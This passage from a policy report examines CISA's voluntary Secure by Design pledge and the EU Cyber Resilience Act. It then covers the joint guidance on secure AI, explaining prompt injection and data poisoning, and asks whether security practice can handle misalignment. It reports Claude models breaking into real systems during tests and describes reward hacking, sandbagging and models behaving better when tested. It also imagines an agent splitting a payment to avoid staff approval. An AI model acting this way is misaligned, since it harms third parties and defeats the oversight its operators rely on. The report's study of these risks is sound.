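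CISA also said on the page that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge". Cable explained that the agency did not want to both bring companies together and judge them, and that it planned to find an independent organisation to judge them instead. CISA also intended to publish reports on the goals it could measure from public data. No independent audit of the signers seems to have appeared. Nearly everything known about their progress therefore comes from the companies themselves, and those with good news had more reason to publish it.

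Figures on attacks give a rough outside check on the pledge, and they aren't encouraging. In August 2026 CISA published a review of software flaws covering the two fiscal years to September 2025. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common types would have counted as "unforgivable" under a standard that the research organisation MITRE proposed in 2007. These figures show that any improvement among signers was too small or too recent to change the overall pattern. They can't show that the pledge failed, because the catalogue includes old products and products from companies that never signed.

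The pledge guaranteed little. In January 2025 Ivanti, which had signed at the launch, disclosed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in a product that lets employees reach their company's network from home. The flaw was a buffer overflow, the kind of memory error that Aleph One had described in 1996. Ivanti hadn't broken its promise, because it still had four months to demonstrate progress and could have met the goal on classes of flaw by working on a different class.

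### The European alternative

The European Union has made similar demands compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, covers almost all software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based.

| | CISA's pledge | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Make measurable progress in reducing default passwords | Ship the product with secure settings |
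| Security updates | Get more customers to install them | Provide them free, normally for at least five years |
| Reports from outsiders | Publish a policy that permits testing in good faith | Adopt and enforce a policy for handling reports |
| Flaws under attack | Publish a timely public record | Warn the authorities within 24 hours |
| Penalty for failure | None | A fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

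Most of these duties don't apply until 11 December 2027. The Act's rules for the bodies that will assess certain products took effect in June 2026, and the duty to report started on 11 September. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix available. It must send similar reports about severe security incidents affecting a product. The reporting duty also covers products that were already on sale.

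The Act is less strict than the list of duties suggests. Makers of most products will assess their own compliance, as signers of the pledge do, but European authorities can demand the evidence, order a maker to correct a product and take it off the market if the maker refuses. The Act also leaves out many services that people use only through a website, probably including chatbots used in a browser. It does cover downloadable apps and any remote processing by the maker that the apps need to work, which could include part of an AI developer's servers.

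It is too early to know whether the Act makes products safer, but companies have been preparing for it. Zhukov (2026), in *Why "secure by design" is the new standard for open source*, presents secure-by-design practices as a way for open-source software to comply. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) found that only 20 of the 40 large companies in Germany's DAX share index gave outsiders a way to report security flaws in 2023, but 37 did by January 2025.

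The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may explain part of that increase, but probably not all of it. By January 2025 it had been in force for only a month, and its requirement for a disclosure policy would not apply for almost three years. Other new EU security rules may also have contributed. The researchers had contacted all 40 companies about the subject, which may have prompted some to act. A reporting channel is also one of the cheapest items on either list, so the German figures provide little evidence of whether companies would rewrite old code to comply with a law.

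### After the campaign's leaders left

The campaign lost all three of its leaders within a few months. Cable left CISA in January 2025, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures on 21 April, according to MeriTalk. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Lord and Zabierek were taking the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer and that the campaign's future was in doubt. *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (TechCentral.ie, 2025) reported that companies had been urging CISA to scale the campaign back. This suggests that some of them found the pressure uncomfortable, which counts in the campaign's favour.

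CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, told CyberScoop that the agency's approaches would "evolve" but that its commitment to the principles remained. CISA has kept that commitment in its publications. Its notice on the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, an annual list of common programming mistakes, describes Secure by Design as a current initiative. So does Secure by Demand, its advice to buyers, which includes suggested questions for a software maker before signing a contract. The list of signers has kept growing, and the August 2026 review again urged makers to eliminate whole classes of flaw.

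CISA still runs the campaign, but apparently with less ambition. In 2024 Cable described plans for a tougher second year, in which signers would have to give up some of the practices CISA considers most dangerous. There is little sign that this happened. Help Net Security noted that the August review did not address why years of voluntary pledges had "underdelivered".

Lord and Zabierek have continued this work outside government, first at the Institute for Security and Technology and since November 2026 at the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit they founded. They plan to measure the state of software security and to change the market forces and policies that shape it. Those measurements would supply some of the independent evidence that the pledge lacked. Their interest in changing market forces and policies suggests that they don't expect appeals to companies to be enough.

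### What persuasion can change

The companies that improved most had strong reasons of their own. *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026) traces Microsoft's security overhaul to years of embarrassing hacks. Microsoft began the work in November 2023, six months before the pledge existed. It says it assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers for 11 months, which is far more than the pledge asked for. Snowflake promised to stop accepting passwords alone by November 2025, but only after the thefts from its customers. CISA's campaign gave companies a common list of tasks and may have made these changes faster or more thorough, but it is hard to find a large, expensive change that a company made mainly because CISA asked.

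Persuasion seems to work reasonably well for smaller changes, such as publishing a disclosure policy or adding a field to public records. These cost a company very little, and it may make them sooner if its competitors already have. But someone has to keep up the pressure. The Record reported that Britain's voluntary cybersecurity pledge, which also has no means of enforcement, attracted few companies despite an appeal from a minister. A researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, said he would be surprised if most of Britain's largest listed companies weren't already meeting an equivalent standard. If he is right, most of them didn't sign even though they could have done so without changing anything.

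This suggests that CISA could persuade AI developers to adopt measures that cost little or protect their own property, such as stronger logins for staff who can reach a model's files, or a clear way for outsiders to report flaws. Persuading them to delay a profitable model while researchers study its behaviour would be much harder, for much the same reasons that it is hard to persuade software makers to rewrite old code.

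Advocates who still want an AI version of the pledge could improve on the original. Companies should agree to publish the same few measurements so that outsiders can compare them. Before anyone signs, CISA should choose an independent body to check the figures. In 2024 it left that step until after 248 companies had signed.

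## The 2023 joint guidelines for secure AI development and the guidance that followed

On 27 November 2023, CISA and the NCSC jointly published the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which was CISA's first detailed advice to AI developers. The revised Secure by Design paper had extended its principles to AI in a few lines a month earlier, and the guidelines explained what applying them would involve. The agencies have since added advice on deployment, data, industrial equipment and AI agents. The UK government also turned the guidelines into a code of practice, which became the basis of a European standard.

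### Authors and readers

The NCSC led the drafting and CISA helped develop the text, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. Another 21 agencies and ministries endorsed it, for a total of 23 bodies from 18 countries. These bodies include the NSA, the FBI and agencies from every G7 country and from Chile, Israel, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea, but none from China.

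Seventeen companies and research organisations also contributed to the guidelines, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, RAND and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. The agencies didn't say what each organisation contributed. Still, people who work on AI safety had some access to the drafting, which matters to anyone hoping to influence the next document.

The guidelines came out less than four weeks after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments had discussed the risks of the most advanced models. But CISA stressed in its announcement that the guidelines apply to "all types of AI systems, not just frontier models". The main readers are "providers", meaning organisations that put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. This includes both a company that trains its own model and a bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's. The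 NCSC listed sole traders among the intended readers of its announcement. The drawback of this breadth is that advice a sole trader can follow will not be very demanding for OpenAI.

The guidelines are voluntary. Companies don't have to sign anything, report their progress or admit an inspector.

The guidelines' main principle, taken from Secure by Design, is that the provider of each component should take responsibility for the security of everyone who uses it further down the supply chain. A provider that can't remove a risk should tell those users what they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

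### Attacks on AI systems

AI systems have the same weaknesses as other software, plus some of their own. The guidelines are mainly concerned with three kinds of attack.

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker writes text that a language model treats as an instruction. The attacker may type it into a chat window or hide it in an email or web page that the model reads during another task. Prompt injection is much harder to prevent than SQL injection because a language model receives its instructions and text from other sources as a single stream.

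In *data poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from, which can include feedback from users. For example, they might plant web pages that cause a model to recommend a malicious program whenever a particular phrase appears. The developer may not find out until after training, if at all.

An attacker can commit *model theft* by copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or by sending it many questions and training an imitation on the answers. Similar questioning can sometimes recover parts of the training data, such as personal records.

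### The four stages

The agencies divided their advice into four stages of a system's life. At the **design** stage, providers should first be confident that AI is right for the job, then work out who might attack the system and how users, the organisation and wider society would be affected if part of it were compromised or behaved unexpectedly. When choosing a model, they should consider that a simpler one may be easier to interpret. They should treat any model file from outside as untrusted code, because loading it could run a hidden program. They should also restrict what an AI component can do to other systems.

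During **development**, the provider should check its suppliers and keep records of its data, models and prompts. It should list everything worth protecting, including any test results that reveal "potentially unsafe capabilities", which could help an attacker. The agencies also expect that AI developers will build up a lot of technical debt (engineering shortcuts that save time now and cause trouble later) because they work quickly and have few established standards.

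Most of the protection against theft comes at the deployment stage. Providers should control access to their models and watch for suspicious patterns of queries. As soon as they finish training a model, they should compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. They should also plan for security incidents and release a system only after testing its security, for example by having a team attack it.

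Once the system is in operation, the provider should monitor its inputs and outputs for both gradual and sudden changes. Updates should install automatically. A major change to the data, the model or the prompts can alter the system's behaviour, so the provider should test the result as if it were a new version. The agencies also want providers to share what they learn and to let outside researchers look for flaws.

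Much of this would apply to any large piece of software. None of the recommendations sets a minimum standard, so two companies could both follow the guidelines and have very different levels of security.

### A customer-service agent

Suppose an online furniture shop wants an AI agent that can answer customers' questions, look up their orders and issue refunds. The shop doesn't train a model. It sends each request to a large AI developer, which runs the model on its own servers. Under the guidelines the developer is a provider, but so is the shop, because it offers the agent under its own name.

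The shop should first ask whether it needs a language model at all. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, discusses a similar chatbot and suggests that a simpler algorithm may be better if the job is only to summarise messages or judge their tone. If the shop goes ahead, it should expect some customers to try to talk the agent into refunds they aren't owed. It could let the agent see only the logged-in customer's orders, and send any refund above, say, £50 to a member of staff. The shop should build those limits into its order and payment systems, because a successful prompt injection could override them if they exist only in the agent's written instructions.

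During development, the shop should investigate the model's developer and any other suppliers. Sotiropoulos recommends keeping every version of the agent's standing instructions and, if the agent searches documents, recording which ones it retrieved. Then, if the agent starts quoting a false returns policy, the shop can find out whether someone changed a document or the instructions.

Before launch, the shop should test its agent by attacking it, and fix any weaknesses it finds. It should also plan how staff would take over if they had to switch the agent off. After launch, it should watch for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in refunds just below £50. When the developer replaces the model, the shop should repeat its tests.

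| Stage | The shop's job | The model developer's job | Evidence a reviewer could request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Decide whether AI is suitable; limit the agent's access | Explain known risks and prohibited uses | The shop's threat assessment; the agent's list of permissions |
| Development | Check suppliers; track instructions and documents | Record the sources of training data | Supplier reviews; version history; the developer's documentation |
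| Deployment | Test the agent; prepare to switch it off | Protect the weights; test the model's security | Test results and fixes; a record of an incident rehearsal |
| Operation | Monitor conversations and refunds; retest after changes | Announce changes and offer a preview | Logs; alerts and responses; tests of the new version |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes how such a project could go wrong. A company adds a scheduling tool from another supplier to its customer-support agent without properly reviewing the tool's access. The system checks permissions when it starts but not for each request. An attacker who takes over the tool can therefore use the agent's existing permissions to reach customer accounts, and then move to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Following the 2023 guidelines would have given the company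 several chances to prevent this, by reviewing the supplier, limiting the tool's access or keeping the agents separate.

A reviewer would find the model itself harder to assess. The shop can hand over its own records, but it has never seen the developer's training data or the security around the weights, so it can only pass on what the developer has told it. Paperwork also can't show that the agent resists prompt injection, so the reviewer would have to test that by attacking it.

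### What the later guidance added

In April 2024, the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* expanded on the last two stages of the 2023 guidelines. The NSA wrote it with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, mainly for organisations that run another company's model on their own machines or in a private cloud. The agencies were much more specific about preventing theft than the 2023 guidelines had been. They recommended requiring two people to act together to access the model's weights, encrypting the weights, keeping the keys in separate secure hardware, and isolating the storage from the rest of the network. They also recommended that organisations demand a threat assessment from the model's developer and hire outside experts to try to break in before launch.

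This is the most useful document in the series for anyone worried about stolen models, but it isn't aimed at frontier developers running their own models. They have the most valuable weights to protect and could adopt nearly all of the advice. The agencies excluded organisations that use a system someone else has deployed, so the document doesn't apply to the furniture shop either.

In May 2025, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, a paper on training data. The 2023 guidelines had told developers to document their data. The new paper recommended digital signatures, so that a developer can tell who supplied a dataset and whether anyone has changed it since. It also described how poisoning works. For example, many public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an address that has expired and put new content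 there for the next developer who downloads the dataset.

CISA and its Australian counterpart led the work on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, where a wrong answer from a model could injure someone. The agencies advised operators to keep people responsible for decisions, make sure the plant could fail safely if the AI failed, and not let large language models make safety decisions.

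On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced the guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies sorted the risks into five groups:

- an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity;
- the organisation designs or configures the system badly;
- the agent behaves in ways nobody intended, with or without an attacker;
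- a fault spreads between connected agents and tools;
- nobody can establish who or what was responsible for an action.

The agencies recommended never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access and, as Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* notes, keeping human approval for high-impact actions. Their strictest advice was to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The furniture shop's agent would arguably fail that test, since it handles customers' accounts and money, and so would many agents already in use. The agencies observed that agents were increasingly operating in critical infrastructure and defence, so they were asking many organisations to scale back their existing use.

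Later in 2026, CISA, the NSA and NIST added their practices for incidents that an AI system causes itself.

The later documents are more specific than the 2023 guidelines, but fewer countries backed them. The deployment and agentic papers came from the same five English-speaking countries, compared with 18 countries for the 2023 guidelines.

### From advice to a standard

The UK government went furthest in turning the guidelines into something a company could be held to. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a draft code between May and August 2024. Of 123 responses, 80% supported the approach and 11% opposed it, according to the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025.

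The code has 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, for safely disposing of old models and data. It also assigns duties more precisely than the guidelines did, distinguishing between those who create an AI system, those who run it and those who control its data. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The code is voluntary, so its requirements bind only companies that choose to follow it. But a customer can write them into a contract, which would be difficult with the looser wording of the 2023 guidelines.

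DSIT then took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which writes technical standards for companies in Europe and beyond. In April 2025, ETSI (2025) published a specification that divided the 13 principles into 72 provisions. After a vote of national standards bodies, it became a full European standard that December, published as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, according to EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

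The standard repeats the code almost word for word, so the advice gained status without becoming much stricter. For example, to prevent model theft, developers whose weights could be confidential "shall put proportionate protections in place". A developer could take that to mean an isolated vault or an ordinary password-protected server.

By my count, 49 of the 72 provisions contain a requirement and the other 23 are only recommendations. Most of the provisions closest to AI safety are recommendations, including those on building in a capacity for human oversight, making the system's outputs easy for people to assess, and using independent security testers. Companies must keep logs, but they are only advised to analyse them for unexpected behaviour.

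Sotiropoulos deliberately left the question of how to check compliance to the standards bodies, which have their own process for writing tests. In January 2026, ETSI was still developing a companion document on how to assess a system against the standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. That month ETSI (2026) also introduced a general method for checking AI systems continuously, because an audit can go out of date when a developer retrains its model.

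The standard isn't law, and Estonia's catalogue entry links it to no directive or regulation. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents it as a way to support the cybersecurity provisions of the EU AI Act, but other European standards bodies are responsible for the standards that will underpin that Act. Contracts may matter sooner than legislation. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects growing demands on companies that use agents, partly through US government procurement, and advises them to keep records of how they reduced the risks.

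CISA helped write the original guidelines, but a British ministry and a European institute turned them into a standard with little CISA involvement. A sentence that advocates get into joint guidance may therefore become a requirement in Europe but remain advice in the United States.

### Evidence of adoption

There is little evidence about how many AI developers follow this guidance. Companies aren't asked to sign up to the guidelines or the UK code, or to report on their use, so there is no list of participants like the one for CISA's pledge. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, written for the NCSC, Claire W promised regular reviews and invited feedback on how organisations had used the guidelines, but the agencies don't seem to have published any results.

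Some developers take measures that match the advice. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. The NSA and its partners had recommended this requirement a year earlier. But Anthropic had promised stronger security for more capable models in September 2023, before the guidelines came out, and it helped with the guidelines, so the company may have influenced the agencies rather than followed them.

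Governments and standards bodies have clearly drawn on the 2023 guidelines. ETSI has also mapped its standard to American and Singaporean guidance, so a company that follows one can see how much of the others it already meets. This makes adoption easier, but it isn't evidence that developers have changed what they do.

### What the documents leave out

None of these documents sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer must add protections or stop. One such threshold could be the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the 2023 guidelines, the developer of a model with that ability should release it only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", and the agencies ask the same of the furniture shop. The agencies put safety tests outside the scope of the guidelines.

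The agencies knew about the larger risks. Their reading list includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety. They also argued that cybersecurity is a precondition for safety. This is fair, because a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards, though even a perfectly secure model can be dangerous.

The British government pursued thresholds separately, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. This is a sensible division of labour, since cybersecurity agencies have no special knowledge of biological weapons. But it means a developer could follow all of CISA's advice without deciding what would make a model too dangerous to release.

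The documents give a little more guidance on when not to use AI. The guidelines tell providers to be sure that AI suits the task, the UK code requires a documented assessment before a company creates a system, and the agentic paper suggests eliminating low-value work instead of automating it. These provisions address whether an organisation needs AI for a particular job. A company whose business is training frontier models will conclude that it does, and the documents don't prompt it to consider whether it should train its next model.

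Verification is the other large gap. The agencies ask developers to test their systems, keep records, and sometimes bring in outsiders, but nobody has to show the results to a government. The hash is one of the few things a customer can check without trusting the developer's account. The customer can use it to confirm that a model file is the one the developer released, but not to learn how the developer trained the model or what the tests found. The furniture shop can't check the hash because it never receives the file.

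## Whether treating AI as software can cover misalignment

CISA has long experience protecting files and the machines that hold them. Whether that experience helps with misalignment depends largely on how far the agency can apply its claim, made since 2023, that AI is a type of software.

### The argument from software

*Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, which Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring published on CISA's website in August 2023, states that "AI is a type of software system." Lai led the agency's work on AI security, and Spring was a senior technical adviser. They thought that discussions of AI often involved "mysticism". AI may process data in unusually powerful ways, but they argued that its makers should still begin with the security practices that the software industry already expects.

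Lai and Spring wrote, for example, that a program that opens model files should stop any code hidden in them from running. They also wrote that AI developers should use the public numbering system that gives each software flaw a standard name, and that a product's list of components should include its models and the data behind them. They complained that AI engineers had skipped many such steps and that this would cause them serious problems later.

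They accepted that some problems are specific to AI, such as images designed to make a self-driving car misbehave or to hide an object from a security camera's software. But they argued that these problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also break into the server with methods that have worked for years.

Treating AI as software appeals to CISA partly because existing software rules then apply to AI. In January 2024, *CISA Presentation for NIST Secure Software Development Workshop for Generative AI* (Spring and Stanley, 2024) proposed adding NIST's new practices for generative AI to a form that CISA was preparing. The government's software suppliers would use the form to attest that they followed secure development practices. Adding the AI practices would not require Congress to pass a law about AI.

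In a November 2024 blog post, CISA extended the argument to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail by acting like an attacker or a careless user. It presented AI red teaming as one part of the testing that software makers have done for decades, so evaluators could adapt existing methods instead of inventing a new discipline.

### What the argument gets right

Much of AI security is ordinary security. Model weights are files on servers, and a thief can reach them by stealing a password, exploiting an unpatched machine or bribing an employee. The programs that run a model and handle users' requests are conventional code with conventional flaws. Developers depend on outside libraries, datasets and contractors, any of which an attacker might compromise. A security team can work on all of these problems without understanding how the model produces its outputs.

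Software can also cause harm without an attacker, so calling AI software doesn't exclude such harm. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, partly because of programming errors, and nobody had tampered with it. Engineers who write software for aircraft and medical devices have worked to prevent such failures ever since.

But Secure by Design is narrower than software engineering as a whole. Lai and Spring quote CISA's definition, under which a product should reasonably protect against "malicious cyber actors successfully gaining access" to devices, data and infrastructure. This definition covers only harm that involves an intruder. Even though AI is software, practices for keeping intruders out of software won't necessarily deal with everything that can go wrong with AI. Most of the disagreement is about whether those practices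 are enough.

### Where misalignment differs

Testers usually judge a program by comparing its behavior with a specification. A website visitor shouldn't be able to run database commands, so a site that allows it has a flaw. Nobody has written a comparable specification for a general-purpose AI model, which its developer wants to be helpful and honest in millions of situations that nobody has listed. Developers instead train the model on something they can measure, such as whether its code passes a set of tests. The model may then learn to score well without doing the task, perhaps by rewriting the tests. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. In these cases the training process works as the developer built it, but it rewards the wrong thing.

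The objection that AI lacks a specification is easy to overstate. Plenty of ordinary software has vague requirements too, and some requirements for AI are clear enough to test, such as not breaking into other companies' computers. The lack of a specification causes the most trouble where good behaviour depends on judgement, or where a bad answer looks like a good one.

Misalignment is also harder to repair than a software flaw. When a researcher finds a buffer overflow, the maker can identify the faulty lines, rewrite them and issue an update. A model's tendency to deceive people is spread across billions of numbers, and researchers can't yet reliably tell which of them to change. The developer can retrain the model, give it new instructions or filter its answers, but each of these may improve its behaviour in the cases the developer tests and leave the tendency intact elsewhere. A public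 flaw record could describe a model that sometimes lies about tasks it failed to finish, but there might be no corrected version to recommend. No known training method rules out deception the way Rust, a memory-safe language, rules out most buffer overflows.

Security teams commonly start by asking who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get in. But a misaligned model already has access, because the operator gave it the permissions it needs for its work. Better protection of the weights would stop a thief from copying the model, but it would not stop the model from misusing those permissions.

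The most awkward difference between AI and other software is in testing. A capable model may notice signs that a situation is artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. A red team still learns something definite if it provokes bad behaviour, but if it finds none, it learns less than it would from testing a web server, which doesn't behave better under test.

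Conventional software can cheat in tests as well. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted, and malware often checks whether it is running on an analyst's machine. But a person wrote that cheating into the code, where an investigator could find it. An AI model could learn to cheat during training without anyone intending it, and there may be no written instruction for an investigator to find.

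### Treating the model as an insider

Security professionals have a good reply to much of this, because they already plan for people and programs inside a network that can't be trusted. Banks require two people to approve a large transfer, give staff access only to the accounts they need, and keep logs that employees can't alter. Analysts run suspicious programs on isolated machines. None of these measures depends on knowing a person's motives or having a full specification of the program, so a company could apply them to a model it doesn't trust. Some AI safety researchers have adopted this approach, which they call "AI control", and design safeguards that should hold even if the model is trying to defeat them.

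This reply supports much of CISA's position. An agent that can't reach the internet can't attack a company over it, whatever its aims. But the comparison with employees is weaker than it looks. A second signature helps at a bank because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same moment, whereas two copies of a model share whatever fault training gave them. This is a practical problem for AI companies. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they were testing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he gave the volume of data as the reason. Using a different model as the monitor should help, though the two may have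 learned similar habits from similar data.

Containment also becomes less useful as companies give models more important work. A model that writes a company's code and runs its experiments can do harm through that work without escaping containment. Anthropic's risk report treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can, and a model could spread it across many tasks, for example by doing slightly poor research on how to detect misaligned models. No single result need look suspicious, and an access log would show only the model doing its assigned work.

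### How the agencies' view changed

CISA's first definition of an AI security incident largely treated AI as software. The working definition, in the playbook of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems it enables, or the information they hold. It doesn't mention a model doing harm of its own accord.

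CISA and its partners went further in their guidance on agentic AI, released on 30 April 2026, which told organisations to assume that agents might behave unexpectedly and to plan for this. In its press release, the NSA (2026) listed "goal misalignment, specification gaming, deceptive behavior" among the risks. These terms come from AI safety research. The press release also placed AI security within "established cybersecurity paradigms", so the agencies had widened their existing approach rather than replaced it.

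Two weeks later, NIST held a workshop on how to respond when AI goes wrong. Raunak and Cihon (2026) opened it by proposing, in *AI Incident Management*, to divide AI incidents into two categories. An AI system is the object of an incident when someone attacks it, such as by stealing a model or poisoning its data, and the subject when its use or failure harms someone. They borrowed the definition of attacks on AI from CISA's playbook but had to write a new one for harm caused by AI. The new definition covered problems as varied as criminals using a model to help make a bioweapon, chatbots encouraging users' delusions, invented facts, and reward hacking. They proposed separate recommendations for each category.

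More than 400 people took part in the workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the workshop report in November, kept both categories. It also listed remaining work, including collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and deciding how to divide responsibilities among a model's developer, the organisation that deploys it and its users. These are basic tasks, which suggests how new the subject is to the agencies.

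The problem became much less theoretical over the summer of 2026, when, as Johnson reported, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA responded with their Key Practices.

### Defining a control incident

The Key Practices contain the closest thing to an official definition of misaligned behaviour that CISA has endorsed. NIST, NSA and CISA count an event as a control incident only if an agent's actions are significant, were not instructed by the operator or an adversary, and compromise policies or controls that the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight.

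The operator's policies may be "explicit or implicit", so an agent can breach a limit that nobody thought to write down. This addresses part of the specification problem. A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it needs no outside victim. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which no control incident occurred but there was an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

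The definition does not refer to the agent's motives, so an engineer can apply it by comparing the agent's logs with its task, without taking a position on whether models have goals. Even people who find talk of AI motives far-fetched can use it, and that probably includes many of CISA's usual partners.

A control incident can also be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, as the attack on Hugging Face was, because the agencies define control incidents by their source and cybersecurity incidents by their target.

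The NSA (2026) used a looser definition in its press release: significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". An agent that obeyed an attacker might count, since its user didn't intend the result. An agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a sealed laboratory might not, because it affected nothing outside. The definition in the agencies' joint document excludes the first case and includes the second, and it is the better one to cite.

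The agencies divided their ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. To prepare, an organisation should decide what will count as an incident or a near-miss, how it will score severity, and how outsiders can report that its agent has harmed them. The agencies left severity scores for future work, so for now two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the same behaviour was "significant".

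Deciding to resume a project can be as important as deciding to pause it. Johnson reports that the agencies want senior executives to take part in both decisions after hearing about the risks. The agencies also want independent outside auditors to assess the companies' controls and monitoring.

The reporting stage has three practices: coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and share information publicly. Notification would let officials see incidents across companies, which no single company can do. But all ten practices are voluntary, so a company could keep an incident to itself without violating the document. Whether the 2015 Act protects a company that does report is a separate legal question.

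State laws may not fill the gap. LawAI, a legal think tank, doubts that existing laws clearly cover incidents of this kind, because a company must report only if several disputed conditions all hold. For example, the company might have to know that an incident signals greater risk to the public. Often nobody can know that before the investigation that the report is meant to start. The agencies' own definition could cause the same problem if companies wait to report until they are sure that an action was both significant and uninstructed.

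### Four cases

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to particular events.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's hidden text makes an agent reveal customers' data | No | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company's systems without instruction | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment it had no authority to make | Yes, if significant | Probably not |
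| A model reasons about protecting its goals in training, but does nothing | No | No |

Suppose someone sends the furniture shop an email containing hidden instructions (a prompt injection), and the shop's agent responds by sending back other customers' addresses. This harms the shop, but an adversary directed the agent, so the agencies wouldn't class it as a control incident. CISA's existing advice applies well: limit what the agent can read, and find out how the message got through. Classification gets harder if the agent does more than the attacker asked. If it also deleted the logs without being told to, the deletion could be a control incident inside an ordinary attack, and investigators would need to work out which actions the hidden text had requested.

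It is no longer rare for AI models to break into real systems without being told to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had connected them to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

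These events fit both of the agencies' categories, but the definition doesn't distinguish a model that believes its target is part of a simulation from one that suspects the target is real and carries on. The difference matters to safety researchers because only the second case suggests that the model is willing to harm people to finish a task.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the summer's incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Treating AI as software deals well with the operational failure. A correctly configured test environment would have prevented the four intrusions, but it would not have changed how the models reasoned, and they would have carried the same tendencies into their next task.

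Even incidents that leave records can be hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. In August, the company found an intrusion from January in that set. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about. This result is somewhat reassuring, but it depends heavily on one version of Claude reviewing the transcripts of other versions.

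The unauthorised payment is the case furthest from CISA's usual work. Suppose the furniture shop lets its agent pay suppliers but requires staff to approve any payment above £5,000. To secure a delivery before a deadline, the agent splits a £9,000 bill into two payments below the limit and sends both. There is no intruder, and the agent uses its own account and working permissions. But it gets around a rule meant to keep a person in charge, so this is a control incident if the shop regards £9,000 as significant.

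The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among the events outside "cyber domains". But the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident that they quote includes violations of "acceptable use policies", so a lawyer could argue that the split payment counts as an incident. The classification may make little practical difference, since the shop would want to stop the agent, preserve its logs and recover the money either way.

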